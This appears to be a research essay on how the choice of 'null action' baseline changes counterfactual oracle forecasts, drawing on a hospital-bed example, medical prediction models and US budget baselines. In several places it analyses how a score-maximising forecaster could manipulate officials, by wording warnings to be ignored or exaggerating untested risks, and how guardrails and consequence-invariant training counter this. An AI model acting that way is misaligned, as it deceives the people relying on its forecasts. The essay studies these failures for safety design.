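The stepwise baseline removes only this Monday's answer and keeps the effects of all the earlier ones. Suppose the system gave a 30% probability of a shortage last Monday, and the ministry responded by opening 60 beds. This Monday, answering as if its new answer were missing, the system gives 4%, which is the probability with the 60 extra beds open. An official who concludes that last week's warning was exaggerated may close the beds, and the probability could return to 30%. To find out whether the city still needs them, she has to ask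 what would happen if the ministry closed them.

A year of such forecasts also doesn't describe the history of a city without forecasts, because each week's baseline leaves out only that week's answer, and the next week's baseline includes it. Armstrong makes a related point about agents in a comment on Krakovna's post, arguing that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

Interference and offsetting, however, require a system that gains from bringing the world closer to the baseline. A system that only reports what would happen without its answer has no incentive to bring that world about. Scoring can restore the incentive. If the ministry scores baseline forecasts against what happens after officials have read them, a warning that prevents the predicted harm counts as an error. A system that maximises this score could therefore raise it by wording warnings so that officials ignore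 them, which would be a form of interference. The counterfactual oracle avoids this because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

Both kinds of system can also have a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The coffee in the car would spill in the crash anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. A ministry that can no longer cope without its forecasts has a similar problem if it compares them with issuing no forecast. When a commenter asks whether the baseline should account for how good or bad the default is, Krakovna replies that it is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. Alex Turner suggests in the same discussion that designers could train a simpler policy to stand in for doing nothing, so that the car in the comparison stays on the road.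 The ministry's equivalent might be to show officials last year's figure for the same week, but they would probably act on that too.

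## How far apart are the answers, and which can be used?

An invented example shows how much the null action can change the answer to a single question. Suppose the probability that the city's hospital beds run out within 30 days is 0.60 if the ministry takes no emergency measures, and 0.10 if it postpones operations and opens spare wards. If the ministry takes these measures with probability a, the probability of a shortage is

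0.10a + 0.60(1 − a) = 0.60 − 0.50a.

The null action changes the answer only by changing a. If nobody had built the system, the ministry would have kept its own surveillance team, whose reports would lead it to act half the time. After an unexplained silence, officials suspect the guardrail has blocked a warning, and they act with probability 0.7. If the report lies unread, they assume somebody would have told them about anything urgent, so the probability is only 0.1. If they know a random draw erased the answer, they have no reason to suspect bad news, but some call the hospitals to find out more, and the probability is 0.3.

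Suppose officials read the answer for one of these baselines and act with a probability equal to the number they read. The reaction map is then f(q) = 0.60 − 0.50q. The last column of the table gives the true probability of a shortage after they read each answer.

| Null action | Probability that the ministry acts in the imagined world | The system's answer | Probability of a shortage after officials read the answer |
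|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| System never existed | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.425 |
| Erased answer, known to officials | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Unread answer | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |

The highest answer is more than twice the lowest, although every row has the same patients and beds. (Ten years without the system would probably have changed the number of beds too, but the example leaves this out.) Silence gives the lowest answer because alarmed officials avert much of the danger. The surveillance team averts less of it, and a few telephone calls avert less still. Hardly anyone acts when the report goes unread, so that answer is close to the full 0.60.

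After release, the order is reversed, and the lowest answer leads to the highest probability of a shortage. The answer 0.25 is low only because the frightened officials in the imagined world acted 70% of the time. Real officials who read it are reassured and act only a quarter of the time, so the probability of a shortage rises to 0.475. Officials who read 0.35 also act less often than they would have with their surveillance team. In the other two rows, officials who read the answer act more often than in the imagined world, so a shortage becomes less likely than the system said. Each answer is wrong by 1.5 times its distance from 0.40, the only self-consistent answer.

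Over 1,000 such Mondays, a ministry would have about 475 shortages if it always read the answer for silence and about 325 if it always read the answer for an unread report, even though both systems would have answered their questions correctly.

The two premises in the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, deletion and a predefined mitigating action, give an even wider range. The answer is 0.45 if officials know about the deletion, and 0.10 if the mitigating action is the full set of emergency measures. Officials who read 0.10 would take those measures only a tenth of the time, which makes the true probability 0.55. The second instance of the Scientist AI might detect that publishing this number is dangerous, but under the proposal it can't change the number.

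The guardrail in the 2026 design would also treat these answers differently. Bengio and colleagues have it compare each release with silence. Suppose the harm it checks for is a shortage, which has a probability of 0.25 after silence, and its threshold is a 0.5 increase in log-odds. Releasing the answer for an unread report raises the log-odds by about 0.37, so the Scaffold lets it through. The increases for the other answers are about 0.59 for erasure, 0.80 for a system that never existed and 1.0 for silence, so the Scaffold withholds all three.

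### How the order can change

The order of the four answers depends on how officials behave. Suppose the system has crashed on many earlier Mondays and nothing bad followed, so officials who see a blank screen now act with probability 0.05. The answer for silence rises from 0.25, the lowest of the four, to 0.575, the highest, although the definition of silence, the beds and the patients are the same as before. After officials read this answer, the probability of a shortage is about 0.31.

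The gaps also depend on how well the measures work. The gap between two answers equals the difference in how often the ministry acts, multiplied by the reduction in risk when it does. If the measures lowered the probability of a shortage only from 0.60 to 0.50, the original four answers would be 0.53, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.59, and a ministry could probably ignore the differences. If the measures did nothing, all four would be 0.60.

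These numbers come from arithmetic, not from a trained model. None of the papers on oracles or the Scientist AI discussed above trains one model under several of these baselines and compares its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's company experiment comes closest, but it tests only erasure. Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines, but for penalties on agents acting in small simulated worlds. We therefore don't know whether a trained predictor would distinguish between the four questions or give much the same number for all of them.

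Researchers could easily extend the company experiment by giving each company a different profit after a blank, an unopened forecast and a known erasure, then testing whether one network learns all three. Finding out how real officials react to each would be harder, and in the ministry's case those reactions account for the whole difference between the answers.

### What a baseline answer is good for

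The choice of null action makes no difference for facts that no reader can change. Reading an estimate doesn't change how many patients were admitted last Friday or whether a virus spreads through the air. Similarly, Heitzig proves that if the reaction map is constant, his proposed oracle's answer is the ordinary probability of the event given the facts in the question.

This group of questions is smaller than it may seem. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will this spacecraft achieve orbit?" as an example of a question for the Scientist AI. The answer can affect the launch, though not the laws of physics, because engineers who read a low probability may look for a fault and repair it.

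Sometimes a reader needs only the best option from a list, and that option can stay the same even if the probabilities change. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether the oracle stays silent or people read its answer. For such a question, an oracle whose answers are always public gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle. They consider the worst questions to be those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

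This can go wrong in their example of fictional companies. An oracle names the company that will make the largest profit and publishes a forecast equal to that company's baseline profit. The publicity raises the profit by 30%. The best company would make 25 without publicity, so any company with a baseline profit of at least 20 can overtake it if the oracle names it. The oracle could therefore name any of the top six companies and be right. The counterfactual oracle has only one correct answer, but an investor who reads it still learns little about why that company did best.

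#### Warnings

Holtman writes that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies. By this standard, the answer of 0.55 for an unread report did well. The ministry acted on it more than half the time, which lowered the risk to 0.325. The forecast missed the true probability by 22.5 percentage points because the report reduced the risk by that amount.

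This defence doesn't apply to every baseline. The answer for silence is off by the same amount in the other direction, because it describes a city whose officials have already averted much of the danger. A ministry that wants a warning needs an imagined world where people do as little as possible about the risk. Of the four null actions in the example, the unread report gives that world, though silence would do so instead if officials had learned to ignore blank screens.

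A ministry can also learn only a limited amount from a warning that doesn't come true. If it acts and the beds last, it may have averted a serious danger, or there may have been no danger at all. If it acted on 100 forecasts of 0.60 and its measures cut the risk to 0.10, it would expect about ten shortages. It would expect the same number if the risk had been 0.10 all along and the measures were useless. The ministry could distinguish the two cases by taking no measures on some Mondays, but officials who believed the warnings would be reluctant to do that.

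#### The objection that the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects that the premise of such a question is false once somebody has read the answer. He doesn't regard the influence of answers as a fault, since people consult an oracle to be informed and moved by it. He therefore asks what will happen after somebody has read the answer, and his oracle reports a set of probabilities when several are self-consistent.

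His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much money the startup raises and how hard everybody works. The probability of success is 0.40 if the oracle gives no answer. If it announces 0.40, his formula gives a probability of about 0.31. To decide whether to leave her job, the founder needs the probability after the announcement, so 0.40 is too optimistic.

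The objection is equally strong for somebody who is affected by the ministry's reaction but cannot control it. Suppose an insurer will pay $10 million if the beds run out, and officials have just read the answer for silence, which is 0.25. An insurer who uses that figure as the probability will expect to pay $2.5 million. The true expected payment is $4.75 million, because reading the answer made officials less careful.

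The objection has less force for the official deciding whether to open spare wards. She wants to know how bad things would be without her intervention so that she can prevent that outcome, and it doesn't matter that it may never happen. A probability that already includes her response would help her little. At the self-consistent answer of 0.40, for example, the ministry takes the measures 40% of the time, and she can't tell from the number alone whether the remaining risk comes from useless measures or from Mondays when nobody took them.

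But Heitzig's point exposes a weakness in all four baselines, even when they are used only as warnings. An official who has read the answer can't undo that and can only choose what to do next. The danger under "nobody read the answer" is useful to her only to the extent that it resembles the danger if she now does nothing. In the example, the unread report gives a fairly close figure, 0.55 instead of 0.60, but the figure for silence is far off.

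#### Market forecasts

With market forecasts, the best question to ask depends on how many people will read the answer. Take the company that makes a profit of 6 if the public sees no forecast and 7.8 if the public sees a forecast of 6. If one small investor reads the forecast privately and has a hundredth of the public's effect, the profit is about 6.02, so the baseline answer of 6 is accurate enough for her. If a newspaper prints that answer, readers who rely on it will be wrong by 1.8.

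Bengio and colleagues agree with Heitzig that a public forecast should take its own effect into account. Their 2026 paper gives the example of a price forecast, which should be consistent with how the market would move after its release. Silence is a particularly poor baseline when a forecast normally appears on a fixed date, because traders will probably react to its absence. The private investor wants to know how the market moves on an ordinary day without her forecast, not on a day when traders are reacting to a missing one.

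#### Advice

A request for advice may not need a forecast that stays true. The best entries in Armstrong's oracle contest were requests of this kind. They had the oracle predict people's own future work, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* describes their purpose as automating or speeding up difficult human work.

The ministry could ask what emergency plan its staff would write after six months if no answer arrived. Once officials have the plan, nobody needs to spend six months writing it, so the forecast is false in Heitzig's sense. The plan can still be good, because its value depends on whether it would keep the beds from running out, and officials can examine that by reading it.

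The null action still affects the quality of the plan. Staff alarmed by a silence may write it in a hurry, and staff who think a finished plan is sitting in an unopened report may hardly try. If the system had never existed, the surveillance team would still be employed and might write a better plan than anyone now at the ministry could, but that plan might rely on the team's own weekly reports, which the real ministry no longer has. For this kind of question, whoever specifies the baseline should care more that capable staff do the work under conditions like the real ones than that the imagined Monday is typical.

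### Asking about the action

A ministry deciding whether to take emergency measures can ask how likely a shortage is under each choice. The answers are 0.60 without the measures and 0.10 with them.

Either premise can still come true after officials have read the numbers, whereas "nobody read the answer" cannot, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to these premises. 0.60 remains right if the ministry does nothing, and 0.10 remains right if it takes the measures, as long as reading the numbers affects the shortage only through the ministry's decision.

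The two numbers also contain all the information in the earlier answers, except guesses about how officials behave. Anyone who thinks the ministry would act half the time can work out 0.35 from them. But an official who reads only 0.35 can't tell whether the measures would cut the risk by 50 percentage points or by one. To give a baseline answer, the system has to estimate how often the ministry acts and mix that estimate into the number the ministry wants to use to decide whether to act.

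Suppose a shortage costs $10 million and the measures cost $3 million. If the ministry takes the measures, the expected cost of a shortage falls to $1 million, for a total of $4 million. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $6 million, so the ministry should act. But if it has only the answer for silence, it may compare the expected loss of $2.5 million with the $3 million cost of the measures and decide to do nothing.

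A baseline answer can also lead to the opposite mistake. If the measures cost $5.2 million, acting costs $6.2 million in total, slightly more than doing nothing. But an official who reads 0.55 calculates an expected loss of $5.5 million and may take the measures anyway. In both cases, the right choice depends on the difference between 0.60 and 0.10, which makes the measures worth up to $5 million.

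The ministry can add other options to the list. If postponing operations without opening any wards costs $1 million and leaves a 0.25 probability of a shortage, the expected total is $3.5 million, which beats the full set of measures at $3 million. The ministry could not have learned this from any baseline answer.

Naming the action also works when no single public forecast can be right. Suppose the ministry takes the measures whenever it reads a probability above 0.5, and never otherwise. The true probability is then 0.60 after any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.10 after any higher forecast, so no answer is self-consistent. The answers of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 all leave the city with the full risk, while 0.55 removes most of it.

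*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that, in general, there may be no correct forecast of an outcome that the forecast itself affects. It proposes conditioning the forecast on a further variable. For the ministry, that variable would be whether it takes the measures, and the two conditional probabilities are correct whatever rule it uses to decide.

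Fornasiere and colleagues already suggest some uses of this form for the Scientist AI, such as asking whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions or whether steering left would avoid a collision between a car and a child. They also describe training questions about how likely an event would be if the system were to output a given answer q. Those questions trace out the reaction map, so they could supply the last column of the ministry's table. They help someone deciding what to publish, such as the designer of a Scaffold, but an official deciding about spare wards needs the questions about wards.

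#### What can still go wrong

The questions about measures must treat the ministry's decision as an intervention. Suppose half of all Mondays fall in severe influenza weeks and half in mild ones. The probability of a shortage is 0.9 without measures and 0.2 with them in severe weeks, and 0.3 without measures and zero with them in mild weeks. These average to the example's 0.60 without measures and 0.10 with them. But past officials took measures in 90% of severe weeks and only 10% of mild ones, so in the records, shortages follow 18% of Mondays with measures and 36% of Mondays without. A predictor that only conditions on the ministry's decision would report these figures, and measures that cut the risk by 50 percentage points would seem to cut it by 18.

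The ministry can also check only one of the two answers against what happens. If it takes the measures, nobody finds out whether 0.60 was right. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating their own counterfactual questions an open problem, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to reports that nobody issues. If the ministry took the measures every week, its system's estimate for doing nothing would become steadily harder to test.

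Scoring only the answer that can be checked would create a new incentive to mislead. As in the bank example, the expected quadratic score is higher for an accurate forecast of 0.10 than for an accurate forecast of 0.60. A system that maximises this score would therefore do better if the ministry took the measures, even when they cost more than they are worth. It could persuade the ministry to take them by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing, since nobody would then test that forecast. Choosing randomly between the two actions can correct the scoring, but it would sometimes leave the city without measures it needs. The Scientist AI's training is designed not to use such a score.

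Finally, officials have to specify which action they mean and who else will see the numbers. "Taking measures" might mean opening 20 beds on Friday or 200 beds tonight. If a newspaper prints the 0.60, patients may rush to hospital before the beds run out, making a shortage more likely whatever the ministry decides. The pair of answers would then need an assumption about what the public reads.

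## What have human forecasters learned from choosing a baseline?

The ministry's numbers are invented, but forecasters in medicine and government budgeting also have to decide what "no action" means before they forecast. Medical researchers predict what will happen to patients whom doctors may later treat. Budget officials estimate how a new law would change the deficit compared with not passing it. In one recent case, the choice of baseline determined whether a tax law appeared to raise or lower the deficit.

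### Risk without treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program learned from the records that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk fell below average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

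For example, suppose 30% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if doctors sent them home, 5% would die in intensive care, and 95% of them go to intensive care. Their recorded death rate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 6%. In one of the project's real datasets, 10.86% of 14,199 pneumonia patients died, so a model would correctly learn that asthma patients die less often than pneumonia patients overall. But if a hospital used this model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send the asthma patients home, and 30% of them would die.

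The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as that pregnancy lowers the risk because pregnant women receive aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that let them change the weight on asthma by hand. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on the project's data, and it made the same error. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

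Changing a weight by hand removes an obvious mistake, but it doesn't show what the risk would be without treatment. If nearly every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, the records contain very little information about what happens to asthma patients who don't.

Doctors often use a predicted risk to decide whom to treat. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out that this assumes the prediction is the risk without treatment, but some patients in the data began treatment after the time of the prediction. If the treatment helped them, the model understates the risk for a patient who will get none. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give the example of QRISK3, which predicts a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Nobody in its data was taking statins at the start, but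 some people began taking them later. A doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins may therefore prescribe them too rarely.

### Four answers for one kidney patient

Van Geloven and colleagues compare four ways to handle treatment that starts after the prediction, using records of 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. They predict death within ten years, and the treatment is a kidney transplant, which 749 of the patients received. T is the time until death, V is the time until a transplant, and h is the ten-year horizon. The last column gives the estimates for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis.

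| Strategy | Event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | T ≤ h | The patient dies, with transplants continuing as in the past | 43% |
| Composite | T ≤ h or V ≤ h | The patient dies or gets a transplant | 95% |
| While untreated | T ≤ h and T < V | The patient dies before getting a transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | T ≤ h, with V set to infinity | The patient dies in a world without transplants | 59–62% |

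The hypothetical risk is a range because the researchers estimated it in four ways. Their model uses only age and type of dialysis, and they warn against using it in a clinic, but the differences between the rows are still informative. The 34% figure is the lowest because most of these patients get a transplant, and deaths after a transplant aren't counted. A patient who took it as the risk of dying during ten years on dialysis would be far too optimistic.

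Van Geloven and colleagues recommend only one of the four, the hypothetical risk, for deciding whether to start the treatment. The others depend on doctors continuing to treat patients as they did in the data. *From algorithms to action* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary medical prediction models. Doctors who use such a forecast to change whom they treat undermine that assumption.

But estimating the hypothetical risk also requires the strongest assumptions. Researchers must have measured and corrected for whatever influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcome. The data must include enough untreated patients of every type. Finally, a patient's risk without treatment must be the same in the imagined world as in the real one. This assumption fails if people behave differently because they know no treatment is available, much as officials behave differently when they notice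 a forecast is missing.

The developers of a medical model choose its baseline, often without telling its users. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. For five models, the developers stopped following patients at transplant, which implicitly estimates the hypothetical risk of death without a transplant, but none of them explained this. For three others, they counted deaths after transplants, and for another three, they excluded everyone who later received one. The developers of the remaining five didn't report how they handled transplants, so users can't tell which risk those models estimate.

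Hospitals can check the 43% against the number of patients who die, as long as transplant practice stays the same. They can't check the hypothetical risk as directly, because nobody observes how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the new kidney.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast that matches what happens may still have harmed the people it describes. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds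 it from the patients it would help most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, with these invented survival rates:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the model | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die after the centre starts using the model, but the AUC rises because the two groups differ more.

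van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and they now treat only the group whose prediction is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If doctors give the treatment to patients with good forecasts, and it harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. Whether using the model is harmful depends on what doctors did before. If they treated everyone, they have withdrawn a treatment from patients it might have helped. If they treated no one, a higher AUC means that patients with good forecasts now do even better. How accurate the model was on the old records makes no difference to either conclusion.

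The AUC can also fall because a model is helping. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug to patients the model rates at high risk of a heart attack. Those patients then have fewer heart attacks, so the model is worse at distinguishing patients who have heart attacks from those who don't. A hospital that monitors only the AUC might then stop using the model.

Checking calibration, by comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, doesn't solve the problem. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive, but a model that saves lives also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if, for each group of patients, treatment decisions stay the same or the treatment has no effect.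 A model that is calibrated both times therefore hasn't improved anyone's treatment.

Their simulations produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, but the setting is narrow. Real models use many features, and real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. The results show that accuracy doesn't prove a model is safe, but they don't estimate how many models in use are harming patients.

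Acting on a forecast can also hide its errors. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. When these patients die, nobody learns whether the prediction was wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that this is a problem even when the patient would have died anyway, because the doctors still can't learn from the death whether they were right.

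Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply to an article that called any non-causal prediction model potentially futile or harmful. They consider this overstated because such models are meant to predict outcomes, not the effects of interventions. Their argument is a fair defence of the 43% figure when a patient only wants to know her prospects, but it is weaker when a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treatment.

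### Forecasts chosen to come true or to do good

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, use the asthma case to argue against publishing the self-consistent answer, even though doing so would keep the forecast accurate. Suppose the probability that doctors send an asthma patient to intensive care is four times the forecast risk of death, up to a maximum of 100%. With the invented death rates from before, the only self-consistent forecast is 15%. Doctors then send 60% of these patients to intensive care, and 15% of all the patients die, as forecast. If every patient went, only 5% would die, which is ten fewer deaths per 100 patients.

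Zezulka and Genin also think self-fulfilling forecasts of high risk are harder to detect than false forecasts of low risk. If a hospital sends asthma patients home and many of them die, somebody will notice the model was wrong. If an employment office denies training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and they stay unemployed, the model looks right.

Another option is to publish whatever number leads to the best result. In the asthma example, any forecast of 25% or more sends everyone to intensive care. But people may notice that somebody is steering them. Zezulka and Genin imagine that modellers want to reduce the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work. Caseworkers in Graz reserve the best training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the modellers label more women moderate-risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that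 the estimates have shifted. They suspect that the true risks are higher and start giving places only to people labelled low-risk, who are more often men.

Modellers who choose a forecast for its effects must also decide what counts as a good effect. Some officials may want to train the people who need help most, while others want to spend the money where it makes the biggest difference. A forecast designed for one aim gives officials who favour the other little basis for judging the policy. In an earlier study of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to work better for people at high risk, so the two sides had less to disagree about than they might have thought, and an honest estimate of what training achieves would show them this.

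Zezulka and Genin attribute the problem to how people read ordinary forecasts. "This patient is at low risk" usually means that she is at low risk "if you proceed as usual", but a doctor may think she is at low risk whatever he does. They propose reporting the outcome both with and without treatment, as the ministry did when it asked about its emergency measures. They assume that reporting these two forecasts doesn't change either outcome. This assumption could fail if doctors become complacent about a patient's care after reading that she will do well in hospital, or if an alarmed patient responds less well to treatment.

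### One tax law, two baselines

In public budgets, "doing nothing" can mean leaving the law unchanged or leaving people's taxes unchanged. These differ when a tax cut is about to expire. Suppose a cut worth $100 billion ends next year, and a bill extends it while reducing spending by $10 billion. A *current-law baseline* assumes the cut expires, so the bill adds $90 billion to the deficit. A *current-policy baseline* assumes the cut continues, so the same bill reduces the deficit by $10 billion.

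The US Congress faced this choice in 2025, when many of the tax cuts it had passed in 2017 were about to expire. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act made them permanent and made many other changes to taxes and spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills, compared the act with both baselines. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives the agency's figures for the Senate version, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) gives those for the final law. Both sets of figures run through 2034.

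| Version | Compared with current law | Compared with current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version, June 2025 | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $507.6 billion |
| Final law, July 2025 | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $366 billion |

The two estimates in each row differ by about $3.8 trillion, roughly the cost of continuing the expiring tax cuts. Both describe the same law and the same future taxes, but they make different assumptions about what would happen without the law.

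A 1985 budget law specifies the assumptions that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must use for its usual baseline, as the agency explains in a letter about the Senate version. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee set the other baseline. A budget resolution gave him the authority to adjust for current tax policy, and the adjustments covered 26 provisions of the 2017 act (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). The agency identified the baseline for each estimate, which is much better disclosure than in most of the dialysis studies. Even so, someone who hears only that the law saves $366 billion can't tell that this figure assumes the tax cuts would have continued without the law.

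Supporters of the current-policy baseline can point out that extending a tax cut doesn't lower anyone's taxes compared with the year before. The Washington Examiner calls the method novel and notes that it makes the extension appear free. The current-policy baseline resembles the starting-state baseline for AI agents, while current law is closer to the inaction baseline because it includes the scheduled expiry. The same choice of baseline will come up again when the new act's temporary provisions expire. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), making ten of them permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits.

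Later deficits will not show which estimate was right, because now that the act is law, nobody can observe the deficits that would have followed without it. Actual deficits will also reflect events that the estimates left out. The American Action Forum notes that the projections use a January 2025 baseline and omit later changes in tariffs, immigration policy and the economy. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports that the estimate for the final law also omits the law's own effects on growth and interest rates. Even perfect data on deficits under the act couldn't settle which baseline to use, because the dispute is about what to compare those deficits with.

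### Removing a treatment or removing a forecast

These baselines remove a treatment or a law, whereas a null action removes the forecast itself. The kidney patient's risk of about 60% describes a world without transplants, where her doctor still has a prediction model. The matching number in the ministry's example is the 0.60 probability of a shortage without emergency measures. None of the four null actions gives that number, because officials can still take the measures. Both budget baselines remove the tax act but keep the CBO's estimate, which might persuade legislators to change a bill.

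Asthma patients whom doctors send home face much the same danger whatever the reason. But how officials react to a blank screen depends on why they think it is blank, so we can't predict their reactions from estimates of untreated risk.

Medicine has closer counterparts to a missing answer. Records from before a hospital adopted a model show how doctors treated patients without it. A model that ignores treatment and is trained only on these records therefore predicts roughly what would happen if the system had never existed, as long as medical practice hasn't changed for other reasons. Records from after adoption no longer show what happens without the system, because doctors have been acting on its forecasts.

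The other counterpart is a cluster randomised trial, which van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best way to find out whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which doctors can see the model's predictions, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Doctors without access get no forecast but still have the treatment available, as the ministry does after a random erasure. But the trial withholds every forecast from them until it ends, while erasure removes one at a time. These doctors may also know that colleagues have a model they can't see, so the trial doesn't necessarily show how they would work if nobody had built it.

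## Can the choice of a null action be avoided?

Anyone who reads a forecast knows that the system answered. Newer designs therefore ask what would happen after a particular answer is released, so the question doesn't need a null action to replace the answer. LawZero's 2026 work on the Scientist AI takes this approach, and Heitzig extends it to questions with several self-consistent answers. But LawZero's guardrail still needs a null action to decide whether to release an answer, and Heitzig needs one to calculate his answer.

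### Asking what a given answer would do

The 2025 proposal used questions about a world in which the answer had no influence. Fornasiere and colleagues instead describe training questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for different values of q. With the ministry's reaction map, f(q) = 0.60 − 0.50q, the correct reply is 0.50 for q = 0.20, 0.40 for q = 0.40, and 0.20 for q = 0.80. Each question includes the number the officials read, so nobody has to specify what they would see without a forecast. Each also has a single correct reply, even when several forecasts would come true if released.

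Bengio and colleagues make this idea a requirement. The Predictor must be able to answer questions such as Q(shortage | x, do(answer = 0.20)), and the intervention may change only its estimates of later events. The design assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events also governed similar events in the past. The Predictor would therefore have to learn how officials react to its forecasts largely from how people have reacted to other forecasts.

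The requirement also stops any learning signal from passing back through a released answer. Suppose training works through a chain of events in which officials read Monday's forecast and the beds run out two weeks later. If the signal could pass back through the forecast, training could reduce the error at the end of the chain by changing Monday's number to one that made the later events easier to predict.

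The Predictor supplies these conditional estimates, and the Scaffold has to find a number to release. Bengio and colleagues ask it to look for a q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the self-consistent answer again, applied as a condition on what the Scaffold releases. In the ministry's case the only solution is 0.40, whatever officials would have done after silence or an unread report.

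Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes it from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest expected error when its own effects are taken into account. If the ministry's system minimised its expected squared error after release, it would announce 0.425, and the true probability would then be 0.3875. Its expected error would be slightly lower than with 0.40 because the outcome would be easier to predict. The Scaffold avoids this small incentive to make the world more predictable by looking for a stable forecast.

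A question without do() still has an implicit baseline. Bengio and colleagues first describe the Scaffold's q as an approximate solution of the equation above, but their formula for the guarded system sets q = Q(y | x), which doesn't specify a release. Under that formula, the Predictor must average over the answers the Scaffold might give. If it considered every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would report 0.35 for the ministry instead of 0.40. The two versions agree when answers have no effect, but performative questions need an explicit intervention.

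### Protection through training

A null action makes the reaction map flat, but the new questions don't change the map, so a released answer can still be self-fulfilling. The protection must instead come from *consequence-invariant* training, which never favours one Predictor over another because of what its released answers do to the world.

This forbids more than rewards for good outcomes. Suppose LawZero trained ten versions of the Predictor, let ten newspapers publish their forecasts of bank runs for a year, and kept the version with the smallest errors. It would tend to keep one whose forecasts were self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection, along with any training signal based on predicted or desired consequences. Training may still penalise a Predictor for wrongly estimating what its answers would cause.

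Bengio and colleagues describe one construction that trains the Predictor's beliefs about the past on the fixed dataset, then holds those beliefs constant while training the Predictor to work out what they imply for the future. An error in a forecast therefore cannot change what the Predictor believes about the past. They have not established whether this satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

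That definition uses relabellings of possible futures. A relabelling σ must leave the past alone and preserve the prior probability of every event. For example, it might swap heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question. The definition for a training objective J is similar: it must give a Predictor and its relabelled version the same score. An objective that rewarded Predictors for producing heads would fail this test, because swapping heads and tails would change the scores. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. So is a predictor that answers 50% to everything, which means that the property doesn't guarantee accuracy.

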